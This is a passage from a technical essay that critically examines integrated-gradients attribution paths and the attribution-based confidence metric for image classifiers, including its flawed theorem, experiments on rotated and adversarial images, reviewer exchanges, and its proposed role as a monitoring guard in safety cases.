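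The absolute sum still contains the logit. When the signed sum is positive, the absolute sum equals the signed sum plus twice the total magnitude of the negative attributions, which here is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. So if large absolute sums go with correct predictions, the logit alone may explain it. A fair test compares predictions that have the same softmax confidence. Entropy avoids this problem, since multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged, but it ignores signs, so it is the same for (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0).

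Cancellation might matter because it could make a prediction more sensitive to the loss of a single feature. Suppose the model adds up its features' contributions, and the only other class has a logit of 0. Both inputs then have a logit of 4 and the same softmax confidence of 98%. Removing the largest contribution lowers the first input's logit to 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but lowers the second's to −2, which flips the prediction.

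But a confident, correct prediction can also involve a lot of cancellation. A patient may have chest pain, which suggests a heart attack, but the pain may get worse with breathing, which suggests something else. A network that correctly rules out a heart attack can have large positive and negative attributions. Cancellation can even come from a change to the logits that doesn't affect the prediction. Subtracting $5x_2$ from all three logits of the toy fruit classifier changes the apple attributions from 2 and 1 to 2 and −4, while the confidence stays at 84%.

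Correlated features cause a subtler problem. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal throughout the training data. Then $x_1 + x_2$ and $10x_1 - 8x_2$ fit the data equally well, and both output 2 at $(1, 1)$. With a zero baseline, the absolute values of their attributions there sum to 2 and 18. The second model is more fragile, because at $(1.1, 0.9)$ it outputs 3.8 while the first still outputs 2. However, its absolute sum is nine times its signed sum for every familiar input, so the ratio of the two sums can't rank those inputs. For unfamiliar inputs the ratio can be lower or higher than nine. It is 4.8 at $(1.1, 0.9)$ and 89 at $(0.9, 1.1)$.

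The spread of the attributions is just as ambiguous a sign of confidence. In a photograph of a brick wall, a thousand pixels may each contribute 0.01, which gives a logit of 10 and an attribution entropy of 6.9. If the only other logit is 0, the confidence is over 99.99%. If instead a single feature contributes 0.1 and the rest contribute nothing, the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 52%. Concentrated attributions can also come from a watermark that the network has wrongly learned to rely on.

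Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025), in *TriGuard*, computed the entropy of integrated gradients for five architectures on three image datasets. They took low entropy as a sign of focused and possibly more interpretable attributions. The least accurate network had the lowest entropy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing images), but on CIFAR-10 the most accurate network did. Across all the networks, entropy correlated at −0.45 with the error rate under adversarial attack, so networks with more spread-out attributions tended to be more robust. But this correlation pools three datasets, and the CIFAR-10 networks had both the highest entropies and very low error rates.

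Entropies from different datasets are hard to compare because the maximum depends on the number of input values. It is 6.66 for 784 pixels and 8.03 for the 3,072 values of a small colour image. Images of digits also have large black backgrounds, which get no attribution when the baseline is black. More importantly, these comparisons are between networks, so they don't show whether entropy separates a network's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

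### Conflicts that the attributions miss

The absolute sum can also be too small. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models the chest-pain case with the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ stands for chest pain and $x_2$ for pain that worsens with breathing. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 0. Along the straight line from a zero baseline, the value inside the ReLU is $-0.1\alpha$, so the gradient is zero and both features get zero attribution. The two features strongly conflict, since the output would be 0.9 without $x_2$, but the signed sum and the absolute sum are both zero.

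This doesn't seem to be rare. In the multilayer perceptrons that Dejl and colleagues examined, an average of 49% of the neurons were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Their method gives each feature separate positive and negative scores, so opposing effects remain visible. In early experiments with unfamiliar data, the size of the conflicts varied with the kind of shift. That suggests conflicts could help identify what has changed in the data, but it is weak evidence for a general rule that more conflict means less reliable predictions.

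### Flat stretches of the path

Integrated gradients should avoid saturation by collecting gradients where the output is still rising. But the output often stops rising early. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled 30 ImageNet photographs up from black and found that the activations in the deepest layer it examined of the Inception network hardly changed direction after $\alpha = 0.6$.

One might expect the flat part of the path to add almost nothing to the attributions. Its *signed* contributions do add up to almost nothing, but the individual ones can be large. Take

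$$F(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25)$$

at the input $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. Over the first quarter of the path both gradients are 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and each feature collects 0.5. Over the rest, the gradients are 2 and −2. The output stays at 1, while $x_1$ collects another 1.5 and $x_2$ collects −1.5. The final attributions are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, as they should, but three quarters of the absolute amount collected along the way comes from the flat stretch.

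Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how large this effect is in image classifiers. They split the path at the first point where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise, and computed attributions for the two parts separately. These are averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Position of the split ($\alpha$) | Absolute attribution after the split, relative to before |
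|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 |

Most of the attribution magnitude therefore comes from the part of the path that accounts for only a tenth of the logit's rise. Using total magnitude to measure the strength of evidence means relying mostly on gradients that contributed little to that rise.

As a remedy, Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the part of the path before the split. They ran a deletion test that removed either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked pixels first, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for the early part, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the late part. The order was the same for the other two networks. Adding slight noise to the image also changed the early part's attributions less.

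The late gradients are probably noisier in these networks, but discarding them can hide a real conflict. In the example above, the early part gives each feature an attribution of 0.5, even though resetting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output to 2.

The size of an attribution also depends on the choice of target. The gradient of a probability $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$ in front of the gradient of its own logit. This factor is about 0.001 on a plateau at 0.999, so the plateau adds little to the attribution, but it is 0.24 on a plateau at 0.4, like that of the fireboat picture. Attributions for a probability can therefore be larger for unconfident predictions simply because the softmax function suppresses the gradients of confident ones. A detector that picks up this difference would be using the softmax confidence indirectly.

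*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the end of the path, which Split IG discards. It averages the attributions from many baselines along the straight line from the original baseline to the input. The paper proves that, with evenly spread baselines, this is the same as multiplying each gradient by its position $\alpha$, so the weight rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions then add up to the output minus its *average* along the path. That sum depends on how early the output rises as well as on the logit, but it can be calculated by running the network along the path without computing gradients.

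Kamalov and colleagues show that the weighting cuts the variance of the attributions to a third if the gradients contain independent random noise. Simulations with three small functions are consistent with this. But the weighting also shrinks the attributions. With a constant gradient, they fall to half their size while the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58% of its original value, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution. Kamalov and colleagues did not test the method on a trained network.

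### Noise along the straight line

The magnitude of the attributions depends on the path, even when the function, input and baseline are fixed. For example, the function $F = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives both features an attribution of 0. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives them attributions of 1 and −1. The attributions sum to 0 on both paths, but their absolute values sum to 0 on the straight line and 2 on the other path.

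*Guided Integrated Gradients* tries to find a path that collects less noise. It starts from the observation that, in image classifiers, the gradient along the straight line is often about ten times as large as the part of it that changes the output. The rest points in other directions, towards nearby images with much higher or lower scores. These sideways gradients tend to be similar from one step to the next, so they build up on irrelevant pixels instead of cancelling over the whole path.

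Ideally the path would minimize

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\right| dt$$

which is the absolute attribution collected along the way. Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so the method takes a shortcut. At each step it looks at the pixels that haven't reached their final values, picks the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those towards the input. Because each step depends on the last, the computer can't process the points of one image in parallel. An optional set of anchors, points on the straight line that the path has to pass through, keeps it from straying too far.

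One test used closed paths that lead from an image through two random points and back. Every pixel's attribution for such a round trip is zero when averaged over all possible paths, so any other value counts as error. On the three networks tested, the squared error of Guided IG was 19%, 24% and 28% of the straight line's. The test favors Guided IG, because a method designed to keep absolute attributions small will tend to do well when the right answer is zero.

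A second test measured how well the attributions matched objects that people had marked. The score is an AUROC, with the pixels inside the marked region as the positive cases. *Guided Integrated Gradients* reports these results with a black baseline where the method needs one:

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
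| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guided IG does best on ordinary photographs, but on retina scans it works well only with anchors. Its advantage over integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. On Open Images, averaging over two random baselines raises the score of integrated gradients to 0.600 and lowers that of Guided IG without anchors to 0.607, nearly eliminating the gap. Agreement with human outlines also doesn't prove that the network used the outlined pixels.

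*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes the noise to the gradients of deep networks, which fluctuate more sharply across the input space as layers are added. If that is right, some of the noise in a heat map accurately reflects the gradients, and a deeper network may have larger attributions without being more or less certain. Their method, SmoothTaylor, averages over random points near the input instead of points along a path. They choose points whose output is close to the input's, so the signed sum of the attributions is roughly zero for every prediction and no longer contains the logit.

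### Images unlike the training data

With a black image as the baseline, the image halfway along the path to a photograph is a dim copy of the photograph. With random noise as the baseline, it is a copy covered in speckle. The attributions include the gradients at these intermediate images, so they can reflect the network's reaction to the dimness or the speckle. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, are especially concerned about intermediate images that contain features the original lacks. Noise can create bright and dark spots, and the attributions may then reflect something that isn't in the photograph.

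Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. At each level of blur, it multiplies the gradient for each pixel by the rate at which that pixel is changing, then adds up the products across all levels. The argument for Gaussian blur comes from scale-space theory, the study of images at different levels of detail. Under a few conditions, such as treating all directions alike, Gaussian blur is the only kind of smoothing that never strengthens a bright or dark spot.

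The path also shows when the prediction forms. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge arose while the image was still fairly blurred, while for a Maltese dog it arose at the finest levels of detail, where breeds differ.

Xu and colleagues tested whether blurred images are more natural by recording the last wrong class the network predicted before the right one, for 50 images in each of 100 classes. They measured how far this class was from the right one in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for integrated gradients with a random baseline. The difference is modest, and distance in WordNet isn't an ideal measure. On the blurred path, the most common last mistake for a lemon was a ping-pong ball, which looks like a lemon but is far from it in the tree.

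When Xu and colleagues compared attribution methods with human annotations on ImageNet, Blur IG scored 0.738. Integrated gradients scored 0.710 with a black baseline and 0.729 with black and white baselines averaged. Two methods that highlight whole regions did better, GradCAM with 0.742 and XRAI with 0.836. Xu and colleagues also describe a bias in each path method, towards colour contrasts in integrated gradients and towards shape in Blur IG.

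Attribution magnitude is harder to interpret for Blur IG because its path isn't monotone. A pixel can get brighter and then darker again as the picture sharpens. A pixel that ends brighter than it started can then get a negative attribution, even if the output never falls when a pixel gets brighter. Some of the cancellation can therefore come from the path rather than from conflicting evidence in the photograph.

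### Later paths, and a path without cancellation

Since then, researchers have proposed many other paths. *IG2* (2024) follows the gradient step by step to avoid flat stretches. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* adds coarse structure before fine detail. It also describes a recent hybrid that combines Guided IG's choice of pixels with paths that stay close to realistic images. Manifold IG, which *FRInGe* discusses, gets realistic intermediate images from a generative model, so its attributions depend on that model as well as on the classifier.

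Geodesic IG relates most directly to the size of attributions. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) regard cancellation as a defect and propose an axiom requiring the *absolute* attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. Their path avoids steep regions, and they offer a proof that only the shortest path satisfies the axiom when distance is measured by how much the output changes.

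The proof can't be right in general. For $x_1 - x_2$, every path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives attributions of 1 and −1. Their absolute values sum to 2, but the output doesn't change, so no path satisfies the axiom. The straight line fails even though it is a shortest path, with length zero by the paper's measure. When opposing contributions come from the function itself, no choice of path removes them.

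Geodesic IG may still be useful. Salek and Enguehard masked the top-ranked pixels in 100 photographs, from 1% up to 65% of each image, and plotted how far the predicted probability fell. The area under this curve, where higher is better, was 0.27 for Geodesic IG and 0.21 for integrated gradients. The comparison has no confidence intervals, and Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about one second for integrated gradients.

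Another of their experiments tests magnitude itself. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points, chose a baseline where the score for one class was near zero, and ranked the points by their absolute attribution sums. Ideally, the network would assign every point in the top half of the ranking to that class. Averaged over several noise levels, it assigned about 81% of them to that class for integrated gradients, 89% for the better version of Geodesic IG and 60% for Guided IG. A random ranking would get 50%. But the test compares the ranking with the network's own output, so a perfect score would only mean that the absolute sum, like the signed sum, ranks the points by class as the output does.

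If an attribution method satisfied the axiom, the total magnitude of its attributions would contain no information beyond the change in output. Any further information would have to come from how the attributions are spread over the features, or from how the prediction changes when those features are altered. Attribution-based confidence uses the change in prediction. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the score as the share of randomly generated nearby inputs that keep the original predicted class.

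## Attribution-based confidence

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) proposes attribution-based confidence (ABC), a confidence score that needs only a trained network and the input. Calibration needs held-out examples, ensembles need extra networks, and methods that compare an input with its nearest neighbours need the training data, which the owner may want to keep private. ABC alters the features with large attributions and counts how often the prediction stays the same.

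Jha and colleagues open with a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. The network still classifies it as a yawl after they mask the top 0.2%, or even the top 4%, of the attributions. They then add an adversarial patch, a small image designed to make the network classify the photograph as a banana. Masking the top attributions then often changes the classification back to yawl. They conclude that wrong classifications typically depend on a few features and correct ones on many.

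### From attributions to a score

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input $x$ and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every feature for that class's logit, for example with integrated gradients and a baseline of zeros.
3. Divide each attribution by the feature's value, ignore the sign, and scale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

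4. Make $S$ altered copies of the input, setting feature $j$ to its baseline value with probability $P_j$.
5. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original class. This share, the conformance, is the confidence score.

With a zero baseline, $A_j/x_j$ is just the average gradient from the integrated-gradients formula, before multiplication by the feature's change.

Suppose a model's output is $F = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ and it predicts the positive class when $F > 0$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1.5, so the prediction is positive. The attributions are 2 and 1 and both feature values are 1, so the probabilities of altering $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2/3 and 1/3. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output to −0.5 and flips the prediction, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 0.5 and leaves the prediction positive. Only the copies with $x_2$ altered conform, so the confidence is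 1/3. It would be 1/2 if we chose the feature to alter with equal probability.

The description is ambiguous about how many features are altered in each copy. Jha and colleagues write of selecting a feature with probability $P_j$, which suggests one altered feature per copy. Their algorithm can also be read as making an independent draw for each feature, so that a copy may have several altered features or none. Both readings give 1/3 in the example, but they can give different results in other cases. Under both, copies have one altered feature on average, because the probabilities add up to 1.

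That is a problem for photographs, because setting one of some 150,000 pixel values to zero will hardly ever change the predicted class, so nearly every photograph would get a confidence close to 1. The low scores reported for manipulated photographs must come from altering many more features per copy, but the paper doesn't state how many. It also doesn't give $S$, the number of copies, which affects how precise the scores are. With 100 copies, the estimate of a true conformance of 0.85 has a standard error of nearly 0.04. The GitHub repository *abc*, by trinityQ, is described as containing the paper's experiments, and anyone trying to reproduce the scores would have to start there.

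The ratio $A_j/x_j$ is also undefined for black pixels when the baseline is black, because both $A_j$ and $x_j$ are zero. One can replace the ratio with the average gradient, which is well defined, but then the algorithm sometimes sets a black pixel to black, which changes nothing, and such copies always conform. Or one can give black pixels a probability of zero. Most of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black, so this choice could change the scores substantially.

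### Why not alter features at random

If every feature can either keep its value or go to the baseline, 10 features allow 1,024 copies, and the 784 pixels of a digit allow about $10^{236}$. Jha and colleagues say that measuring conformance by sampling gets exponentially harder as features are added. However, although nobody can try all the copies, a random sample still estimates the share that conform, with a precision that depends on the sample size rather than the number of features.

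The problem is that the share is almost the same for every input. Suppose 10 of 10,000 features would each flip the prediction on their own. Altering one random feature then flips the prediction once in a thousand tries on average, so the true conformance is 99.9%, and a sample of 100 copies will contain no flip about nine times out of ten. If the ten features hold half of the total weight in $P_j$, ABC picks one of them in about half of the copies, and the score drops to about 0.5.

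Jha and colleagues call this importance sampling. Importance sampling normally corrects for the uneven choice by giving less weight to the cases it picked too often. In the two-feature example, copies with $x_1$ altered would count for 3/4 and copies with $x_2$ altered for 3/2, and the corrected conformance would be $\frac13 \times \frac32 = \frac12$, the same as with coin tosses. ABC leaves out this correction, so it measures something different from ordinary conformance rather than estimating it faster.

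They describe the result as a conservative estimate, which is true in the example, since 1/3 is below 1/2, but not always. Because the formula ignores signs, ABC also alters features that count against the predicted class, and in a linear model, removing those can only strengthen the prediction. For $F = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 2$ at $(1, 1)$, the output is 1, so the prediction is positive, and the attributions are 2 and −3. With one altered feature per copy, ABC picks $x_2$ three times out of five, which raises the output to 4, so the copy conforms. Removing $x_1$ would flip the prediction. The score is therefore 0.6, while a random choice of feature would give 0.5. The yawl illustration avoids this problem by masking only positive attributions, but the printed algorithm uses attributions of both signs.

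### What a high or low score means

ABC measures how redundant the evidence for a prediction is, not how likely the prediction is to be right. Suppose that a disease has one perfectly reliable test, $x_1$, and a classifier predicts the disease when $x_1 > 0.5$. The classifier is always right, but its positive predictions all get a confidence of 0, because altering the only feature flips them, while its negative predictions all get a confidence of 1, because resetting the test to zero leaves them negative.

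The example also shows that inputs in the baseline's class have an advantage. Altering features moves an input towards the baseline, so an input that the network puts in the same class as the baseline will often keep that class.

ABC also doesn't fix the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks have on inputs far from the training data. For $F = 2x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, the confidence was 1/3 at $(1, 1)$. At $(2, 2)$, altering either feature alone doesn't flip the prediction, so the confidence is 1 when each copy has one altered feature. It is still 1 at $(20, 20)$ and $(2000, 2000)$, however unlike the training data those inputs are.

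### Theorem 1

Jha and colleagues justify the ratio $A_j/x_j$ with a theorem that, near the input, it approximates the sensitivity (local gradient) of the output to feature $j$.

The proof compares two ways of writing the change in output when the input moves slightly, from $x$ to $x + \delta$. By definition of the gradient, the change is approximately

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\,\delta_k$$

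By completeness, it also equals the total change in the attributions, which the proof writes as

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial x_k}\,\delta_k$$

If only feature $j$ moves, it seems to follow that $\partial F/\partial x_j = \partial A_j/\partial x_j$. The proof then differentiates the formula for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial x_j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha \;+\; x_j\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_j^2}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

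The first term is $A_j/x_j$. The proof drops the second, and that completes it.

One of the two omissions is the second-derivative term. For $F = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the ratio and the dropped term are both 3, so the ratio is half the true gradient of 6.

The other loss comes earlier in the proof, which treats each attribution as if it depended only on its own feature. For $F = x_1x_2$, both attributions equal $x_1x_2/2$, so raising $x_1$ also raises the attribution of $x_2$. At $(2, 3)$, each attribution rises by 1.5 per unit of $x_1$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is the sum of these two rates, 3, but the ratio $A_1/x_1$ is only 1.5. The second derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero, so the whole error comes from the missing cross term.

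| Function | Input | $A_1/x_1$ | Gradient for the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | (2, 3) | 1.5 | 3 |
| $x^2$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row is the saturated function from the original argument for integrated gradients. Jha and colleagues mention as an advantage that the ratio doesn't vanish when the gradient does, which is strange because the ratio has just been shown to approximate the gradient. A referee whose report appears in NeurIPS's *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found the theorem suspicious for this reason and pointed to the dropped second derivative as the likely cause.

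In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Jha and colleagues say that the attribution also saturates, but at a nonzero value, and that they approximate its rate of change as linear. They are right about the saturation. For the function in the last row, the attribution is 1 for every $x$ above 1. But its rate of change there is 0, as is the gradient, so 0.5 is wrong for both.

The theorem holds for linear functions, and Jha and colleagues assume that the linear term dominates. Under that assumption, however, the plain gradient gives the same ratios with a single backward pass. The theorem can't hold in general, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attributions don't determine how the output responds to small changes.

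#### Whether the method needs it

The same referee thought that the method makes sense without the theorem, because most people will accept that altering unimportant features rarely changes a prediction. This seems right, and the method can even benefit when the theorem fails. When ABC alters a feature, it resets it to the baseline, and the local gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of such a large change. Suppose that the saturated function has to exceed 0.5 for a positive prediction. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, yet resetting $x$ to zero flips the prediction. The ratio is 0.5, so ABC treats $x$ as worth altering, which it would not do if the theorem held.

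The weaker claim has exceptions too. The chest-pain unit that Dejl and colleagues describe, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, gives zero attribution to both of its features at $(1, 1)$. A classifier could add a minor third feature, giving $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2) + 0.1x_3$, and raise an alarm when $F$ exceeds 0.5. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 0.1, so there is no alarm. ABC puts all the probability on $x_3$, whose removal wouldn't change the prediction, and reports a confidence of 1. But the prediction depends on $x_2$ alone, since removing it would raise the output to 1.0 and trigger the alarm.

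Without the theorem, there is also no longer a reason to divide by $x_j$. In a linear model, setting a feature to its zero baseline changes the output by $A_j$, not by $A_j/x_j$. Consider $F = 10x_1 + x_2 - 3$ at $(0.1, 5)$, where the output is 3. The attributions are 1 and 5, and only setting $x_2$ to zero flips the prediction. The ratios $A_j/x_j$ are 10 and 1, so ABC alters $x_1$ in ten copies out of eleven and gives a confidence of 0.91. Weighting by the attributions themselves would give 0.17.

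The division also makes the score depend on units. If we measure $x_2$ in a unit one tenth the size, its value becomes 50 and its coefficient 0.1. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions, but ABC's confidence rises from 0.91 to 0.99. Units matter less for images because pixels share one scale. But when two pixels have equal attributions, the division still gives more weight to the darker one, although turning it black changes it less.

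### The experiments

All the tests use image classifiers. In the first group, Jha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and gave it handwritten digits rotated by up to 50 degrees. Accuracy and the average ABC score both fell as the angle grew. Both were also lower on a harder set with random rotations and background pictures. Three selected digits from that set suggest that ABC is lower for digits that would also make a person hesitate, but so few selected examples are weak evidence.

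They then tried two kinds of images that contain no digits, clothing from FashionMNIST and letters from notMNIST. The paper reports the share of each set with a confidence above 0.85. A single threshold gives one point on the receiver operating characteristic curve, which limits the possible AUROC for telling digits from other images. The last column of the table follows from those shares by arithmetic:

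| Images | Share with confidence above 0.85 | Possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70% | – |
| FashionMNIST | 19% | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| notMNIST | 26% | 0.52 to 0.92 |

Joining the known point on each ROC curve to the corners with straight lines gives areas of 0.76 for clothes and 0.72 for letters. ABC clearly responds to the difference between these images and digits, but the areas are unimpressive for such an easy task. A system that accepted only predictions with ABC above 0.85 would reject 30% of ordinary digits and still accept a fifth of the clothes and a quarter of the letters.

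The same figures make it unlikely that ABC is calibrated. If it were, digits with an ABC below 0.85 would have an error rate above 15%. Since they make up 30% of the set, the network would misclassify more than 4.5% of all digits. Networks for this dataset usually misclassify about 1%, so ABC was probably much too low for many correct predictions.

#### Adversarial images

The second group of tests used adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong prediction. On ImageNet, Jha and colleagues used four well-known attacks. FGSM moves every pixel one step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and PGD repeats such steps. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for a very small change that causes a wrong prediction. ABC was low for most of the resulting images, and the results for FGSM and PGD on MNIST were similar.

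DeepFool stops as soon as the image crosses the boundary between two classes, and the basic Carlini–Wagner attack also ends close to it. Almost any disturbance can push such an image back, so one would expect low conformance however the pixels are chosen. The paper compares three attribution methods but omits the natural control of altering the same number of random pixels, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the attributions.

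The test with patches is more favourable to the idea. Jha and colleagues put "banana" and "toaster" patches, at a size setting of 25%, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and used another attack, LaVAN, to add a "baseball" patch of 50 by 50 pixels. ABC was again low for most of the patched images. A patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture from a small area, so the attributions should be concentrated there, and removing those pixels should undo the attack.

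The project poster *Self-Improving Cyber-Physical System. Attribution-Based Confidence (ABC) for Deep Learning Models* (Jha, 2019) gives figures for masking the top attributions directly, without random copies. Masking the top 0.4% exposed 99.71% of the banana patches, 98.14% of the toaster patches and 99.20% of the baseball patches. In another result, for patches of several sizes, masking 0.4% changed nearly 80% of the labels. The poster doesn't explain the difference between these results. Its text also gives no false-alarm rate, the share of clean photographs whose label changes under the same masking, which is needed to judge a detector.

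#### Which attribution method works best

Jha and colleagues computed ABC from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, and tested each version with clothing and letters as the unfamiliar images. DeepSHAP did slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients. The paper plots these results as nine cumulative curves without a summary number, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. DeepSHAP can average over several baselines, and if it did so here, its lead may be due as much to the baselines as to the method.

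#### The missing measures

The paper reports no AUROC, calibration error or selective-prediction curve, although these measures already existed. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed the AUROC for this purpose three years earlier, along with the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. A useless detector's precision equals the share of positive cases, so the area under this curve shows more clearly how well a score performs when errors are rare.

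The paper also doesn't report how much computation ABC needs. With 50 steps of integrated gradients and 100 copies, ABC takes 50 forward and backward passes and 100 further forward passes for each prediction, while an ensemble of ten networks takes ten forward passes. ABC avoids training more networks, which can take a lot of computation, but it is slow to use.

### What the reviewers asked

Reviewers most often asked for a comparison with a calibrated classifier. The meta-review (NeurIPS, 2019) recommended acceptance and asked for a simple demonstration comparing the method with Platt scaling. Jha and colleagues supplied histograms of both scores on ordinary digits and on digits rotated by 50 degrees, and the published paper keeps the histograms for the rotated digits.

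One referee noted that Platt scaling also gave lower confidence to the unfamiliar images, and wasn't convinced that ABC did better. The referee also questioned the premise, arguing that the data for calibration usually exist because developers almost always keep a held-out set to decide when to stop training and to choose settings. This is a fair point about people who build a model, but it is weaker for someone who downloads a finished one. The referee suggested combining the two scores, which would at least show whether ABC adds anything to a calibrated probability, but the published paper doesn't try it.

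Jha and colleagues provided a curve for the rotated digits with backgrounds when they were asked how much accuracy improves if the classifier may abstain. This curve is probably their most useful evidence because it connects the confidence score to mistakes, but the published paper doesn't include it.

#### Sparse attributions

ABC is efficient only if a few features hold most of the attribution. Another referee doubted that this is true for photographs, since heat maps for ImageNet pictures don't look sparse, while images of digits have black backgrounds. Jha and colleagues answered with a plot of attribution magnitude by percentile for ImageNet, in which the large values are confined to the top few percent.

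It is unclear how general this concentration is, and descriptions of the work vary. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Network*, a web page with a different abstract of the same work, Jha (2019) describes concentration as observed in *robust* models, while the poster refers to well-trained models and the published paper to deep learning models in general. The comparison by Mahato and colleagues suggests the opposite, with more spread-out attributions in the more robust networks, though its pooling of datasets limits this evidence.

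The concentration of attributions is supposed to make ABC efficient for all inputs and also to reveal wrong predictions. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if attributions are even more concentrated for wrong predictions, or if correct predictions have enough other evidence to support them. The plot doesn't separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether either condition holds.

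#### The zero baseline

A referee raised the usual objection to black baselines and suggested averaging over several baselines. The reply includes the DeepSHAP comparison but no defense of the zero baseline. The paper mentions that a set of random inputs could serve as the baseline.

The choice of baseline affects ABC in two ways, because the algorithm uses the baseline both to compute attributions and to replace feature values. If the baseline is black, a feature that is already black can't change, even if the attributions are perfect. A photograph full of black pixels is also an odd input, a problem that deletion tests share. For those tests, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes repainting the important pixels with an image generator, Stable Diffusion. This would give ABC more natural copies, but it would require a second trained model,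 and the score was meant for people who have only one.

#### An attacker who knows about the score

All the attacks in the paper target only the network's prediction. One referee warned that an attacker who knows about the attribution step could build an image that is misclassified but still gets high confidence. The published reply doesn't address this. The paper concedes, citing Ghorbani and colleagues, that attributions can be manipulated, but argues that fooling a model and its confidence measure together is harder than fooling the model alone.

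Although checking the confidence makes an attack harder, the attack may still be easy. An attacker could push the image well past the class boundary and spread the false evidence over many pixels, so that no small group of them has much effect on the prediction. Until the method is tested against such attacks, the results on adversarial images apply only to attackers who don't know about the check.

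### Use in safety cases

The most careful outside assessment of ABC is by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard. They wrote templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The templates cover autonomous vehicles and similar systems, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work.

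In one design, three guards monitor a sensor that uses machine learning. An environment guard checks whether the system was built for the current conditions. A behaviour guard checks whether the outputs stay within permitted limits. A health guard checks whether the model itself is functioning normally. If a guard detects a problem, conventional software takes over and, for instance, slows the vehicle down.

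Bloomfield and colleagues propose ABC as a check on whether a model's predictions are reliable. If small changes to the input change the prediction, they reason, the output should be trusted less. They favor ABC because it needs no change to the model and no new calibration after each update. They also say that it treats the model as a black box. This is true with some attribution methods, but integrated gradients requires access to the network's gradients.

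They reject ABC as an environment guard because unfamiliar inputs that resemble each other may all produce the same prediction. An input can lie far from the training data in a region where the prediction is stable, like the point $(20, 20)$ above. They also doubt that ABC works when the network puts an unfamiliar input in the same class as the baseline. They acknowledge some evidence that ABC detects unfamiliar inputs, but not enough to expect it to do so in every application, and they would use it only together with other guards.

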